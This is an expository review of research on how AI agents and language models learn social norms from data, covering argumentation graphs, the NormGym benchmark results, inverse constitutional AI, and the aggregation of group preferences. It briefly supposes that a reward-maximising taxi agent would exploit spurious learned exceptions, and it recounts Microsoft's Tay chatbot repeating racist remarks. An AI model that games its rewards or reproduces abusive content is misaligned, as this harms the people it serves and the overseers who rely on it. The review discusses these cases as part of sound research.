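The two graphs therefore disagree about the exceptions. According to one, a difference in the number of children might matter even if the people saved were crossing legally, and according to the other it can't. They were equally accurate on the same test data, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. This hardly matters for prediction, but if a carmaker wanted to know whether children are an exception to a rule about legal crossing, the answer would depend on the choice of algorithm. Alcaraz sees a different problem, that the bipolar explanation doesn't distinguish between an argument that supports the target and one that defends it by attacking its attackers.

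In the second case, both graphs reject the first outcome, with the same explanation that the people saved by the second outcome were crossing legally. It is hard to tell what weighed against this, because Alcaraz describes the second outcome as saving two more children, but in his table of facts it harms more children than the first. If the description is right, the children were another reason for the same choice, and the explanation omits them. If the table is right, the participant let more children die to save people who had obeyed the law, which makes the case much more striking.

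Nobody has asked the participants whether either explanation matches their reasons, and Alcaraz calls for a study of how intelligible the different versions are. Each explanation describes how the graph reaches its answer, which may differ from how the participant did. For example, a participant might have saved the two legal pedestrians because they were on the left of the screen, but the explanation would still be based on the law.

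The choice of target also affects the explanations. In the taxi example with "stop" as the target, ARIA selects the graph in which "no emergency vehicle" attacks "stop", because that graph has only one attack. When the taxi stops for an ambulance, nothing attacks the target, so nothing needs to defend it and the explanation doesn't mention the ambulance. With "keep driving" as the target, the program rejects the target and gives the emergency vehicle as the reason. For a norm with exceptions, it therefore makes sense to use compliance as the target, so that every departure from the norm is explained.

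### From a departure to an exception

When ARIA adds an attack on "keep driving", it has found a condition in which drivers usually stop. Whether this condition is an exception depends on what people think of those stops. Suppose the invented drivers also tended to stop outside a particular bakery to buy breakfast. The bakery would improve the predictions in the same way as the ambulance, so it would enter the graph as a reason that defeats the prohibition. π-NoCCHIO would then record no violation when the taxi blocks the road outside the bakery. Nothing in the logs would prevent this, because they record only what drivers did.

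Labels that record people's judgements of an action would help. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) starts with cases in which somebody has already decided whether an action is required, forbidden or permissible, and estimates how much weight each reason carries. ARIA could use such labels too, since it accepts any yes-or-no label. If judges marked each stop as acceptable or not, the target could be "this stop is forbidden", which the ambulance would attack and the bakery would not. ARIA would also keep an exception that few drivers use, since the judges could approve of a stop that most drivers wouldn't have made. Judging a few hundred stops takes work, but it requires less expertise than drawing a graph.

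Somebody also has to choose the attributes, and ARIA can only find exceptions that those attributes can express. If the taxi logs had no column for emergency vehicles, the 45 stops would look like violations. No expert decides which argument attacks which, though, and Alcaraz and colleagues expect ARIA to be less prone to human bias than a hand-written graph. Both publications recommend that experts define meaningful values, such as "above average", rather than rely on automatic intervals. They also suggest that language models could propose arguments in future.

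It isn't yet clear how well the learned graphs would work inside the larger system. Alcaraz describes his norm mining review, ARIA and π-NoCCHIO as parts of one end-to-end pipeline, but he evaluated them separately. The taxi in the simulated town learned from graphs he had written by hand. ARIA learned from medical records, flower data and Moral Machine choices, and its norms didn't come from a mining method. So these experiments don't show what happens when a mined norm is slightly wrong, ARIA learns exceptions to it from noisy data, and a taxi then trains on the result. Errors could add up, and a taxi trained to maximise reward would tend to exploit any exceptions that shouldn't be there.

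Alcaraz notes that researchers usually build their own test environments and don't share them. He proposes a public set of environments that come with data from which norms can be learned, so that others can test whole pipelines. For the taxi, researchers might hide a known norm and a few known exceptions in simulated driving logs, run both steps, and count how often the trained taxi stops where it shouldn't or drives on when an ambulance is behind it.

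## Can language models work out a community's norms by watching it?

Language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how it continues, might remove some of the manual work from norm mining. They can generate a one-sentence candidate norm from a description of a scene, so they don't need a list of candidates to choose from.

Earlier programs could also find norms in text, but mostly those that people had stated explicitly. Alcaraz and colleagues describe tools that search contracts and legal documents for verbs such as "must" and "may". One also flags conflicts within a contract, such as a permission that clashes with a prohibition. Norms Miner, the 2016 tool for bug reports mentioned earlier, made some of a software project's unwritten knowledge explicit. These tools depend on the language and type of document, so using them for a new community can require choosing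 new expressions or retraining the program.

### Why NormGym uses arbitrary norms

A language model has read countless descriptions of queues and cafés, so it already knows most common norms. If a robot that runs on one joins the back of a queue, an experimenter can't tell whether it learned this by watching or remembered it from training. Li and colleagues therefore filled NormGym with 50 arbitrary norms, or "silly rules", that no model could know in advance. The norms fall into four families:

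- Access norms limit where anyone may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when an agent may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms share out doors, seats and space. For example, agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right.

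The newcomer joins a simulated café with six to ten agents. Its task might be to order at the counter and then leave by a particular door. It can break the norm, but if it does, a red cross marks it for one step and it loses 20 points. This cancels the 10 points it gets for each of its two goals. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also see another agent sanctioned.

The test runs as follows:

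1. For 200 steps the newcomer moves around the café. At each step it sees where everyone is, chooses a move, and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.
2. It takes its last statement of the norm into three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library or a bank. It can no longer revise the statement.
3. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals within 100 steps and never breaks the norm.

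Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route broke the norm. A program that planned its route without knowing the norm reached all its goals but had a joint success rate of 0%.

### How the models did

The table gives the main results as percentages. The last column is the share of goals the newcomer reached in the café, whether or not it obeyed the norm.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, café |
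|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Humans, best attempt per norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm doubled its score, so its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than obeying it. Success also carried over fairly well to new layouts. Ordinary reinforcement learning transferred much less well. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm for a million steps, and the better of two versions succeeded in 12.7% of café tests but only 2.0% of tests elsewhere. It had presumably learned routes through the café that didn't help in a library.

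The two best models had trouble with different norms. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the queueing tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation, with 48% against 30%. The ranking is less certain than 150 café tests per model might suggest, because each model had only one learning period per norm, and misunderstanding a norm lowered its results on every test of that norm. With 50 learning periods, luck could account for much of an 11-point gap.

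For the human figure, Li and colleagues report only the best attempt at each norm, because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a random half of the 50 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each participant had a 41% chance of solving a norm, at least one of four would solve it 88% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show whether the average person does better than Opus 5. It also didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so the best current models may score higher.

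### Learning from one's own sanctions

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' statements changed over the 200 steps. The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then stalled, although they kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Their statements improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after someone else was sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

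Every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so a single unsanctioned move is enough to show that the move is allowed. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents may not move within six squares of an agent from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves over the next 56 steps without being sanctioned, but the model revised this inference only when it was sanctioned itself.

Part of the difference may come from how the experimenters presented the evidence. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt states in words when the model is sanctioned, while sanctions on others appear as red crosses in the picture. The model's memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps with sanctions, so it soon loses most examples of others acting correctly. The model should also learn more from its own sanctions, since they usually follow moves it had treated as allowed. But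 none of this explains why the model overlooked 173 counterexamples.

This is a serious weakness for an agent that is supposed to learn safely. A hypothetical taxi that learned this way might observe a thousand drivers passing waiting customers and still have to stop on the road and face the consequences before it learned that stopping there is banned.

### Correct norms with false ones attached

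Even when a model found the norm, it often added others. Li and colleagues split each final statement into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Opus 5 often gave four or more rules per norm, and 43% of its rules were spurious, while another 29% just repeated the task instructions. In one case it described a bent queue correctly but also invented an exit route and several off-limits areas. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner also accumulated false norms.

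Joint success is a lenient measure because a newcomer that needlessly avoids part of the café still succeeds if it reaches its goals. But if a designer copied the newcomer's statement into a stakeholder model, an agent trained on that model would obey the false rules as well as the true one.

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether others' actions were permitted. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%, or about 7 of 51 tests, but the trained model still made almost no use of what others did.

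### Inferring what each member believes

In NormGym, a red cross marks a single forbidden move. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied a less informative sanction, the refusal to answer, in *Reading the Room*. A newcomer and two established agents, all small language models, discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. The established agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows the community's norm, and otherwise reply "No response." There are 48 possible norms, such as including a smiley or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". The newcomer has a reason to learn the norm because it answers more questions correctly when the others share their reasoning. It mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more.

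The newcomer could not learn the norms from a record of the last ten discussions, even when the experimenters used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. They then added a "normative module", which rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. The simplest version, Direct Edit, makes the message resemble past conversations without stating any rule. Infer + Edit first states the rule and then applies it. A contrastive version compares messages that the community accepted with those it refused.

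The most elaborate version uses theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. After each discussion, it takes these steps:

1. It compares the established agents' messages with the newcomer's and looks for features that only the established agents use.
2. It states the newcomer's best guess at the norm and what remains uncertain.
3. For each established agent, it infers what that agent believes the norm to be, and how strongly the agent is teaching or enforcing it.
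4. It checks the old guess against the messages and revises it, giving more weight to agents that seem to be teaching.

The module then uses the revised guess to rewrite the newcomer's next messages. This approach is closer than counting actions to the philosophical account of group norms as members' expectations of one another. But the module can infer those expectations only from messages, and its task would be much harder if its instructions didn't specify that the norm concerns surface features such as symbols, required words and formatting.

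One comparison covered six norms and used the same small model, Qwen3 8B, throughout. The theory-of-mind module followed the norm 20.0% of the time, and Infer + Edit followed it 2.1% of the time. The standard error of the 20.0% is 14.8 points, so most of the advantage must come from a few norms. The theory-of-mind module also calls the language model five times per update, while Infer + Edit calls it once, so the extra computation may have helped as much as the reasoning about beliefs. A second layer of inference about beliefs added only about one point.

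Across all norms, the simple Direct Edit did best, averaging 61.4%. This is awkward for norm mining, because Direct Edit never states a norm that a designer could read, check or put into a stakeholder model. The language model also mattered a great deal. Infer + Edit followed the norm 63.3% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but 5.9% with Qwen3 8B.

Some failures probably had little to do with learning norms. Norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase had an average success rate of 61%, compared with 17% for norms that required an exact count. A model may well have learned that its message needs the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Results also varied between almost identical norms. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax".

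### Norms and habits

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one community the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The theory-of-mind module's description of the norm included the bolt, but it also wrongly listed personal habits as requirements: a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The data can separate habits from norms, because if one agent never uses a star and the others still talk to it, a star can't be compulsory.

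Imitating everything that accepted members do could be a sensible, low-effort precaution when a refusal doesn't show which rule the newcomer broke. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited messages to 200 words and introduced lengthy habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying would use up much of the limit. In studies they cite, young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The modules continued to copy, and with Gemma 4 31B both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

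NormGym's version of this experiment had a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six. On one of the other two, where the norm banned leaving by the bottom door, it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and giving way.

The difference has several possible causes. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models in the normative modules, and it had already found the eight norms easy. A red cross also shows which move was wrong, so a habit that never gets one is easier to dismiss. The two studies agree more closely on what the models wrote, since the statements in both included rules that nobody enforced. However, the studies aren't fully independent, because they share two authors.

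The studies also seem to disagree about whether models learn from others' compliance. Compliance barely affected the statements in NormGym, but it was the only evidence available in Direct Edit. Copying a visible feature of a message is probably much easier than noticing that nobody moves on odd-numbered turns.

### Principles from choices between answers

Neither test used data from real communities. Companies that build chatbots do collect many human judgements by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Each record contains a question, two answers and the person's choice, but not the reason for it.

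Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover the reasons. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the constitution c that best reproduces them:

maximise agreement(original choices, choices a model makes with c), with at most n principles in c

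Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair of answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. For every pair of answers, a language model judges whether each principle favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
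5. The program discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

Suppose that, in 100 invented pairs of answers, "prefer the shorter answer" applies to 60 pairs and correctly predicts the choice in 40 of them. Its score is 40 − 20 = 20. "Prefer the answer that refuses to give a drug dose" applies to five pairs and is correct for all five, but the program discards it because 5% is below the 10% limit. This limit can lose rare exceptions in the same way as minimum support in association rule mining.

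The fourth and fifth steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, performance fell on every dataset they tried. A language model can suggest a plausible reason for almost any choice, so the suggestions need checking against the data.

### How well the principles reproduce the choices

Findeis and colleagues faced the same difficulty as NormGym's designers, because language models already share many human preferences. On a set of human choices called AlpacaEval, a model with no constitution agreed with people so often that adding one could hardly improve the result. The researchers therefore also reversed every choice, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. They extracted a constitution from 65 reversed choices and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices when it had the constitution and 27% when it didn't. With 324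 choices for extraction and 324 for testing, it agreed with 61% when it had the constitution and 34% when it didn't.

So the method can extract principles that go against a model's own preferences, but the scores are modest, since guessing would get 50%. Reversing the answers the model gave without a constitution would have worked better than using the constitution, scoring about 73% on the smaller set and 66% on the larger one. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance even with the principles GPT-4o had written.

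Findeis and colleagues also tried the method on two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They picked these two because they had different preferences. One had made 9 choices and the other 12. For each user, the program produced three principles that improved agreement with that user's choices but transferred poorly to the other's. This is encouraging for modelling individual stakeholders, but the researchers tested the principles on the same choices they had extracted them from, and three principles can fit nine choices partly by chance.

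They did the same for two groups of people born in different regions. Group A was known to like answers from a model called Mistral-7b, and Group B was known to dislike answers from Llama-2-7b. The principles suggested that Group A wanted concise answers, while Group B often wanted more detailed descriptions. However, the data for Group A contained only the 30 pairs in which someone had preferred Mistral-7b's answer, so any trait typical of Mistral-7b would fit the data well, whether or not anyone in the group cared about it.

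The method can also find principles that few people would endorse. In data from three sources, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 52% to 58% of the choices it applied to. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices, that several constitutions may fit equally well, and that none can be claimed to reconstruct a person's actual reasoning.

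### From principles to decisions

A constitution also doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict, such as when one favours the shorter answer and another the more polite one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, measures how much this matters by comparing two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and made a judgement. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time.

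The choice of language model also mattered. Votes based on the same principles agreed 81% of the time when they came from the same model and 73% of the time when they came from different models. Clifford and colleagues conclude that one should evaluate a constitution together with the system that applies it. They also found that the usual measures of a single principle (how many choices it covers and how often it is right) don't fully predict how well the whole constitution will reproduce the choices.

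An argumentation graph would fill part of this gap, for example by letting politeness defeat brevity unless the user is in a hurry. Inverse Constitutional AI produces only a ranked list of principles, so a designer who wanted to use them in π-NoCCHIO would still have to learn the attacks between principles with a method like ARIA or draw those attacks by hand.

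## Whose norms do pooled data describe?

A designer who uses π-NoCCHIO can use separate models for the manufacturer and law enforcement, but a single learned model has to represent all the users. Alcaraz justifies this by saying that users tend to share similar patterns. He doesn't test this claim, and it is in tension with his warning that people may have many personal norms. If users fall into groups with different norms, a model built from their pooled records may not describe any group's norms.

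Suppose the invented taxi company collects a second set of logs, which show what 1,000 drivers did on ten occasions each when a passenger was waiting at the roadside. Six hundred drivers always stopped to let the passenger board and 400 never did, so drivers stopped on 60% of the 10,000 occasions. An analyst who requires 90% confidence finds neither a rule to stop nor a rule to drive on, although every driver follows a strict rule.

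ARIA has no such threshold, so it would reach a conclusion anyway. With "keep driving" as the target, it starts with 6,000 wrong predictions. Adding an attack from "passenger waiting" reduces them to 4,000, so ARIA adds it, and the graph treats a waiting passenger as an exception to the ban on stopping. The graph leaves out the rule that 400 drivers follow, and their decisions make up the 4,000 remaining errors.

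The split is visible in how often each driver stops, but not in the pooled rate. If every driver decided at random with a 60% chance of stopping, about six in 1,000 would stop all ten times, and probably none would drive on all ten times. The logs rule this out. With only one moment per driver, though, random choice and a split into two groups could both produce 600 stops out of 1,000. The company therefore needs to observe each driver repeatedly and know who was driving.

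### Telling a habit from a shared rule

The simplest way to separate personal norms from group norms is to count people instead of acts. A driver who makes half of all journeys dominates a count of stops, but counting drivers gives her no more weight than anyone else. Alcaraz and colleagues think this can work when the population is large and one norm dominates. They expect it to fail when there are sub-communities, and in the invented city, 60% of drivers is as ambiguous as 60% of moments. Even a behaviour shared by 99% of drivers might be only a habit, since they all earn money by picking up passengers.

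Sanctions are better evidence of a norm than compliance is, because they show that someone expects others to follow the rule. A driver who avoids stopping only because she is cautious has no reason to honk at colleagues who stop. In a divided city, though, a sanction shows only what the punisher's group expects.

An agent can also ask its peers to confirm a candidate norm, as the agent in the simulated park did. If a taxi in the invented city asks one random driver whether taxis should stop for passengers, the answer is yes 60% of the time. Asking three drivers and taking the majority answer raises this to about 65%, so two identical taxis could easily learn opposite norms. In some methods, the agent watches or consults only a few trusted agents, which the reviewers call "elitism". This reduces noise, but whoever chooses the trusted agents also determines whose norms the method finds.

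The reviewers conclude that distinguishing personal norms from group norms requires evidence of enforcement or shared expectations, not just repetition. They found no unified method for doing this without a central authority. The case in which an agent can observe only one other agent is still an open problem, though they suggest that probabilistic reasoning about that agent's history might help. For instance, if a driver stopped for passengers at one company but no longer did so after moving to another, the change would suggest that she was following her employers' norms rather than her own. This comparison is not possible for a driver who has worked at only one company.

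### Finding the groups

Only nine of the 35 papers in the review address sub-communities. Some cluster agents by behaviour or by how they move together, and others compare the records of separate software projects. Clusters that are too coarse merge groups with different norms, while personal habits are mistaken for group norms if the clusters are too fine.

People who behave alike may also share a role or a situation rather than a norm. The 400 invented drivers who never stop might all work on a fast ring road, where stopping is dangerous. Then all 1,000 drivers could hold the same norm, with an exception for fast roads, and they would appear to form separate groups only because the logs don't record the type of road.

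Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, looked for groups in real data. In a Swiss survey, 388 train travellers each chose nine times between two routes, which differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the travellers cared about three values, namely time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They also assumed that everyone means the same by each value but may weigh them differently. A group's score for a route e is

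score(e) = w₁ × time efficiency + w₂ × cost efficiency + w₃ × comfort

where the weights add up to 1. These weights are the group's "value system". The probability that a member prefers route e to route e′ is

exp(score(e)) ÷ [exp(score(e)) + exp(score(e′))]

The algorithm alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members. It occasionally adds or removes a group at random to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

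More groups predict people's choices better, but eventually some groups become nearly identical. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore measure both "representativeness", the average share of a traveller's choices that the group's weights predict, and "conciseness", the share of choices on which the two most similar groups disagree. The algorithm looks for a high value of

conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness)

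The table compares one value system for everybody with three groups:

| Group | Travellers | Weights (time / cost / comfort) | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 388 | 0 / 0 / 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Comfort group | 262 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time group | 88 | 0.70 / 0.04 / 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost group | 38 | 0.05 / 0.89 / 0.06 | 81.6% |
| All three groups | 388 | – | 84.5% |

The single model predicts four choices in five but gives cost no weight. A railway that relied on it would not know that about a tenth of its passengers choose mainly by price.

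Using three groups instead of one adds only about one correct prediction for every three travellers. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the algorithm puts each traveller in the group that best fits their nine choices. Information the algorithm did not use gives better evidence that the groups are real. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost group (only about six of its 38 members) but 8% of the sample.

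These differences could also reflect the trip rather than the traveller. Someone who pays for speed on business may look for the cheapest ticket at the weekend. Each traveller in the data has only one trip purpose, so the survey can't show whether different groups of people have different priorities or whether the same people's priorities change with the purpose of the trip.

The researchers chose the number of groups, because the algorithm always used as many as they allowed. The formula favoured two, but they preferred three because two raised representativeness only to 81.5%. They also defined the values. A route counted as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and a shorter wait between trains. In the 28% of cases where those two features didn't determine which route was more comfortable, the model could rank the routes either way. The researchers suspect that the single model used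 this leeway, so its "comfort" may include other things that travellers wanted.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of actions and tested it on simulated agents, whose correct groups are known. In one test, 28 agents with 14 different value systems compared car journeys by how well they served achievement (reaching the destination), safety and comfort. The algorithm found only four to six groups but predicted 90.8% of the agents' preferences. In a simpler task about firefighters, with five value systems, it found four groups in eight runs out of ten and all five in the other two, and predicted 96.8% of preferences. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has found every group, because a small group can be merged into a larger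 one that agrees with it on most questions.

### One model per person, and a vote

A designer could avoid choosing groups by modelling each person separately and letting the models vote, an approach known as virtual democracy. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues tried this with answers to the Moral Machine, the online experiment about self-driving cars. They had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, and proceeded as follows:

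1. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, including how many characters of each of 20 types it involved and how many characters there were in total.
2. For each person, they estimated how much weight that person gave to each of the 23 features.
3. They combined the individual models into one summarised model.
4. To decide a new dilemma, the program uses the summarised model to compute the winner, which takes no longer with 1.3 million voters than with a few.

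The data come to about 14 choices per person, fewer than the 23 weights the researchers wanted to estimate, so many different sets of weights fit one person's answers equally well. Errors may cancel out across a million voters, but a single person's model is unreliable, which matters if that person is supposed to recognise their own views in it. Noothigattu and colleagues also could not check the outcome against the electorate, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma.

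Summarising individual models can also bring back the problem they were meant to solve. Suppose each of the 600 invented drivers who stop gives stopping a weight of +1, and each of the 400 others gives it −1. The average is +0.2, so a taxi that follows it always stops, and the average alone doesn't reveal that 400 people object.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) responds to such fairness concerns by learning a separate Moral Machine model for each country and applying a voting rule to the preferences the models predict. It compares the results with the choices of a single combined model over 100 rounds of decisions. One test focuses on alternatives for which the countries' predicted preferences differ strongly, since the choice of voting rule matters most there.

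*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats countries as voters, with 24 weights for each of 137 countries. It leaves out a country if it has fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, or if the fitted model predicts less than half of its answers correctly. Guessing would get about half right, so a country can be included even if its model predicts its people's answers barely better than chance.

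A vote by country takes account of differences between countries but not within them. Each country's weights pool its inhabitants just as the taxi company's logs pool its drivers, so the norms of a minority spread evenly across all 137 countries could be outweighed in every country and never show up in the vote. Treating each country as one voter also gives a country with 1,000 scenarios the same influence as one with a million.

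### Norms that everyone accepts

Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024), in *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, look for norms that all users agree on. One of their examples is a care robot in the common room of a nursing home, where some residents like music and others want quiet. Ideally, the robot would receive the preferences of everyone in the room from their phones and act on the ones they agree on.

Their worked example is a smart assistant in a meeting room. Anna approves of sharing files but not voice recordings, Ben approves of sharing files, and Claire approves of sharing if the assistant notifies people. The program finds what they agree on in four steps:

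1. It extends each preference from general cases to specific ones. A voice recording is a file, so Ben's approval covers it, but Anna's explicit objection stays in place.
2. It withdraws any general preference that has an exception. Anna now approves only of sharing files other than voice recordings.
3. It searches for the most general combination of conditions that has everyone's approval.
4. It turns the result into a norm, here P(share | file, not a voice recording, people notified).

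Serramia and colleagues prove that this procedure covers every case on which the users agree, with as few norms as possible. None of the three users stated the norm it finds. Claire never mentioned files, but the program treats her approval of sharing with notice as covering them. This is risky because people often state a general preference without thinking of every case. Anna would have appeared to approve of sharing voice recordings if she hadn't mentioned them.

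The researchers also offer a weaker version that requires a minimum number of users to agree, instead of all of them. The search, as they define it, considers only conditions that nobody objects to. Lowering the minimum therefore allows a norm when some users have said nothing, but it doesn't let a majority overrule an objector.

In a speed test on 4,200 artificial sets of preferences, each with five users and 100 contexts, the method took about 0.04 seconds on average to find an agreement. That is fast enough for a family or a meeting, but because the preferences were artificial, the test doesn't show how often real people agree on enough for the norms to be useful.

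### Votes, vetoes and arguments

If the 1,000 invented drivers vote by majority on whether the taxi should stop for waiting passengers, the 400 who never stop lose every time, however good their reasons are. A proportional voting rule aims to let a group with 40% of the votes win about 40% of decisions. This suits a series of different questions, because a minority can win on some of those that matter most to it. If the same question keeps coming up, the rule could produce a taxi that picks up six passengers in ten and drives past the rest. Neither group wants that, and other road users can't predict what the taxi will do.

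Because the drivers disagree, the consensus method produces no norm about stopping. The effect on the 400 who object depends on the default. If the taxi may do anything that no norm forbids, it will stop whenever stopping earns a reward, and their objection has no effect. In the meeting room, the same default would let the assistant share a voice recording over Anna's objection. If the taxi may do only what a norm permits, a single objector among the 1,000 drivers can prevent it from picking up anyone at the roadside.

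In an argumentation graph, the number of people who hold a view doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the 400 drive on because stopping would block a cycle lane, and there is no counterargument. That argument then defeats "a passenger is waiting", even if only one driver makes it. If the two arguments attack each other instead, π-NoCCHIO uses its ranking of stakeholders, so whether the minority's view prevails depends on where the designer ranked the minority.

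Argument therefore protects a minority well only if its reasons are in the graph. The logs show that 400 drivers kept going, but not that they were thinking of cyclists. If the company fits one user model to all 1,000 drivers, the minority is not represented in the debate between stakeholders. Alcaraz calls his own method of exchanging arguments naive and expects that letting stakeholders argue strategically would make the outcome fairer, but this wouldn't help a group that has no model to represent it.

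The company could instead look for groups first and then learn a separate graph for each, so that both kinds of driver are represented in the debate. But each graph would then rest on less data, so ARIA would be more likely to treat coincidences as exceptions. The cost group among the Swiss travellers, for example, made only about 340 choices. The designer would also have to rank the two groups of drivers in case their arguments tie, a decision that stays hidden when there is a single user model.

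## Does what people do show what they think ought to be done?

Suppose the invented taxi company has identified a group of drivers who all drive past waiting passengers. Its logs accurately record what they do, but don't show whether they think it wrong to stop or are just not in the habit of stopping. The difference matters because a norm states what people ought to do.

### From facts to values

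The philosopher David Hume argued that one can't conclude what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) applies this argument to machines that learn values from people. If people behave in racist ways, for example, it doesn't follow that they ought to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from people on Twitter. When some of them posted racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay made similar remarks, and Microsoft shut it down immediately.

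The fact that drivers rarely stop somewhere doesn't imply that they must not stop there. A designer could connect the two by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever those are. Kim and colleagues accept that such a premise could work, but ask what facts could justify it.

A defender of norm mining can reply that a stakeholder model describes only what a group considers right, which is a fact about the group. Kim and colleagues themselves draw this distinction when they class "Many people find deception to be unethical" as a descriptive statement and "Lying is unethical" as a normative one. A model of law enforcement can therefore correctly show that the police consider a stop wrong, even if the police are mistaken.

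This answers the objection as it applies to the model. But a designer who trains a taxi on the model's verdicts assumes that the police's views ought to influence the taxi, and the designer can't get that assumption from any log. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests one way to defend it. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and that this doesn't require identifying the true moral principles. Hearing each group's views could be part of a fair procedure, but that claim needs a moral defence.

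Kim and colleagues give facts about people's views a smaller role. They start from ethical principles that have an independent justification, and use observation only to find out what the principles imply locally. For example, a driver on a side street wants to push into traffic without waiting for a gap. In some places other drivers expect this and make room, and in others they consider it wrong. One of the principles requires the action that the driver can rationally believe will do the most good for everyone affected. Where nobody expects the move, it could cause a crash, so the driver should wait. What the driver should do therefore depends on local views of acceptable driving, but the obligation comes from the principle.

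The defender's reply also assumes that the group considers stopping wrong, which can be false even if its members rarely stop. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", in which unconscious influences lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. A manager who believes in equal treatment may still favour applicants who resemble him. A model learned from his hiring record would then misrepresent his view of what is right.

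### What has to be true of a group that has a norm

On Cialdini and colleagues' account, showing that the company's drivers have an injunctive norm would take evidence of what they approve or disapprove of, such as their readiness to sanction one another. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri is more specific about the beliefs involved. In Bicchieri (2014), *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, she argues that we have to know these beliefs before we can tell whether a norm drives the behaviour we observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms sets out her conditions. People follow a social norm because they prefer to conform as long as they have two expectations:

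- Empirical: enough other people conform.
- Normative: enough other people expect them to conform, and may sanction them if they don't.

People follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and think they should too, and what counts as enough varies from person to person. A driver who follows a social norm against stopping would reconsider if she learned that most of her colleagues stop, or that none of them mind. People brush their teeth in the morning whatever they expect others to do, so this isn't a social norm, even though it is very common. According to Bicchieri, moral norms are also unconditional. A soldier can't excuse killing prisoners by saying that his fellow soldiers did it, though someone who hasn't paid their dues can reasonably point out that nobody else pays.

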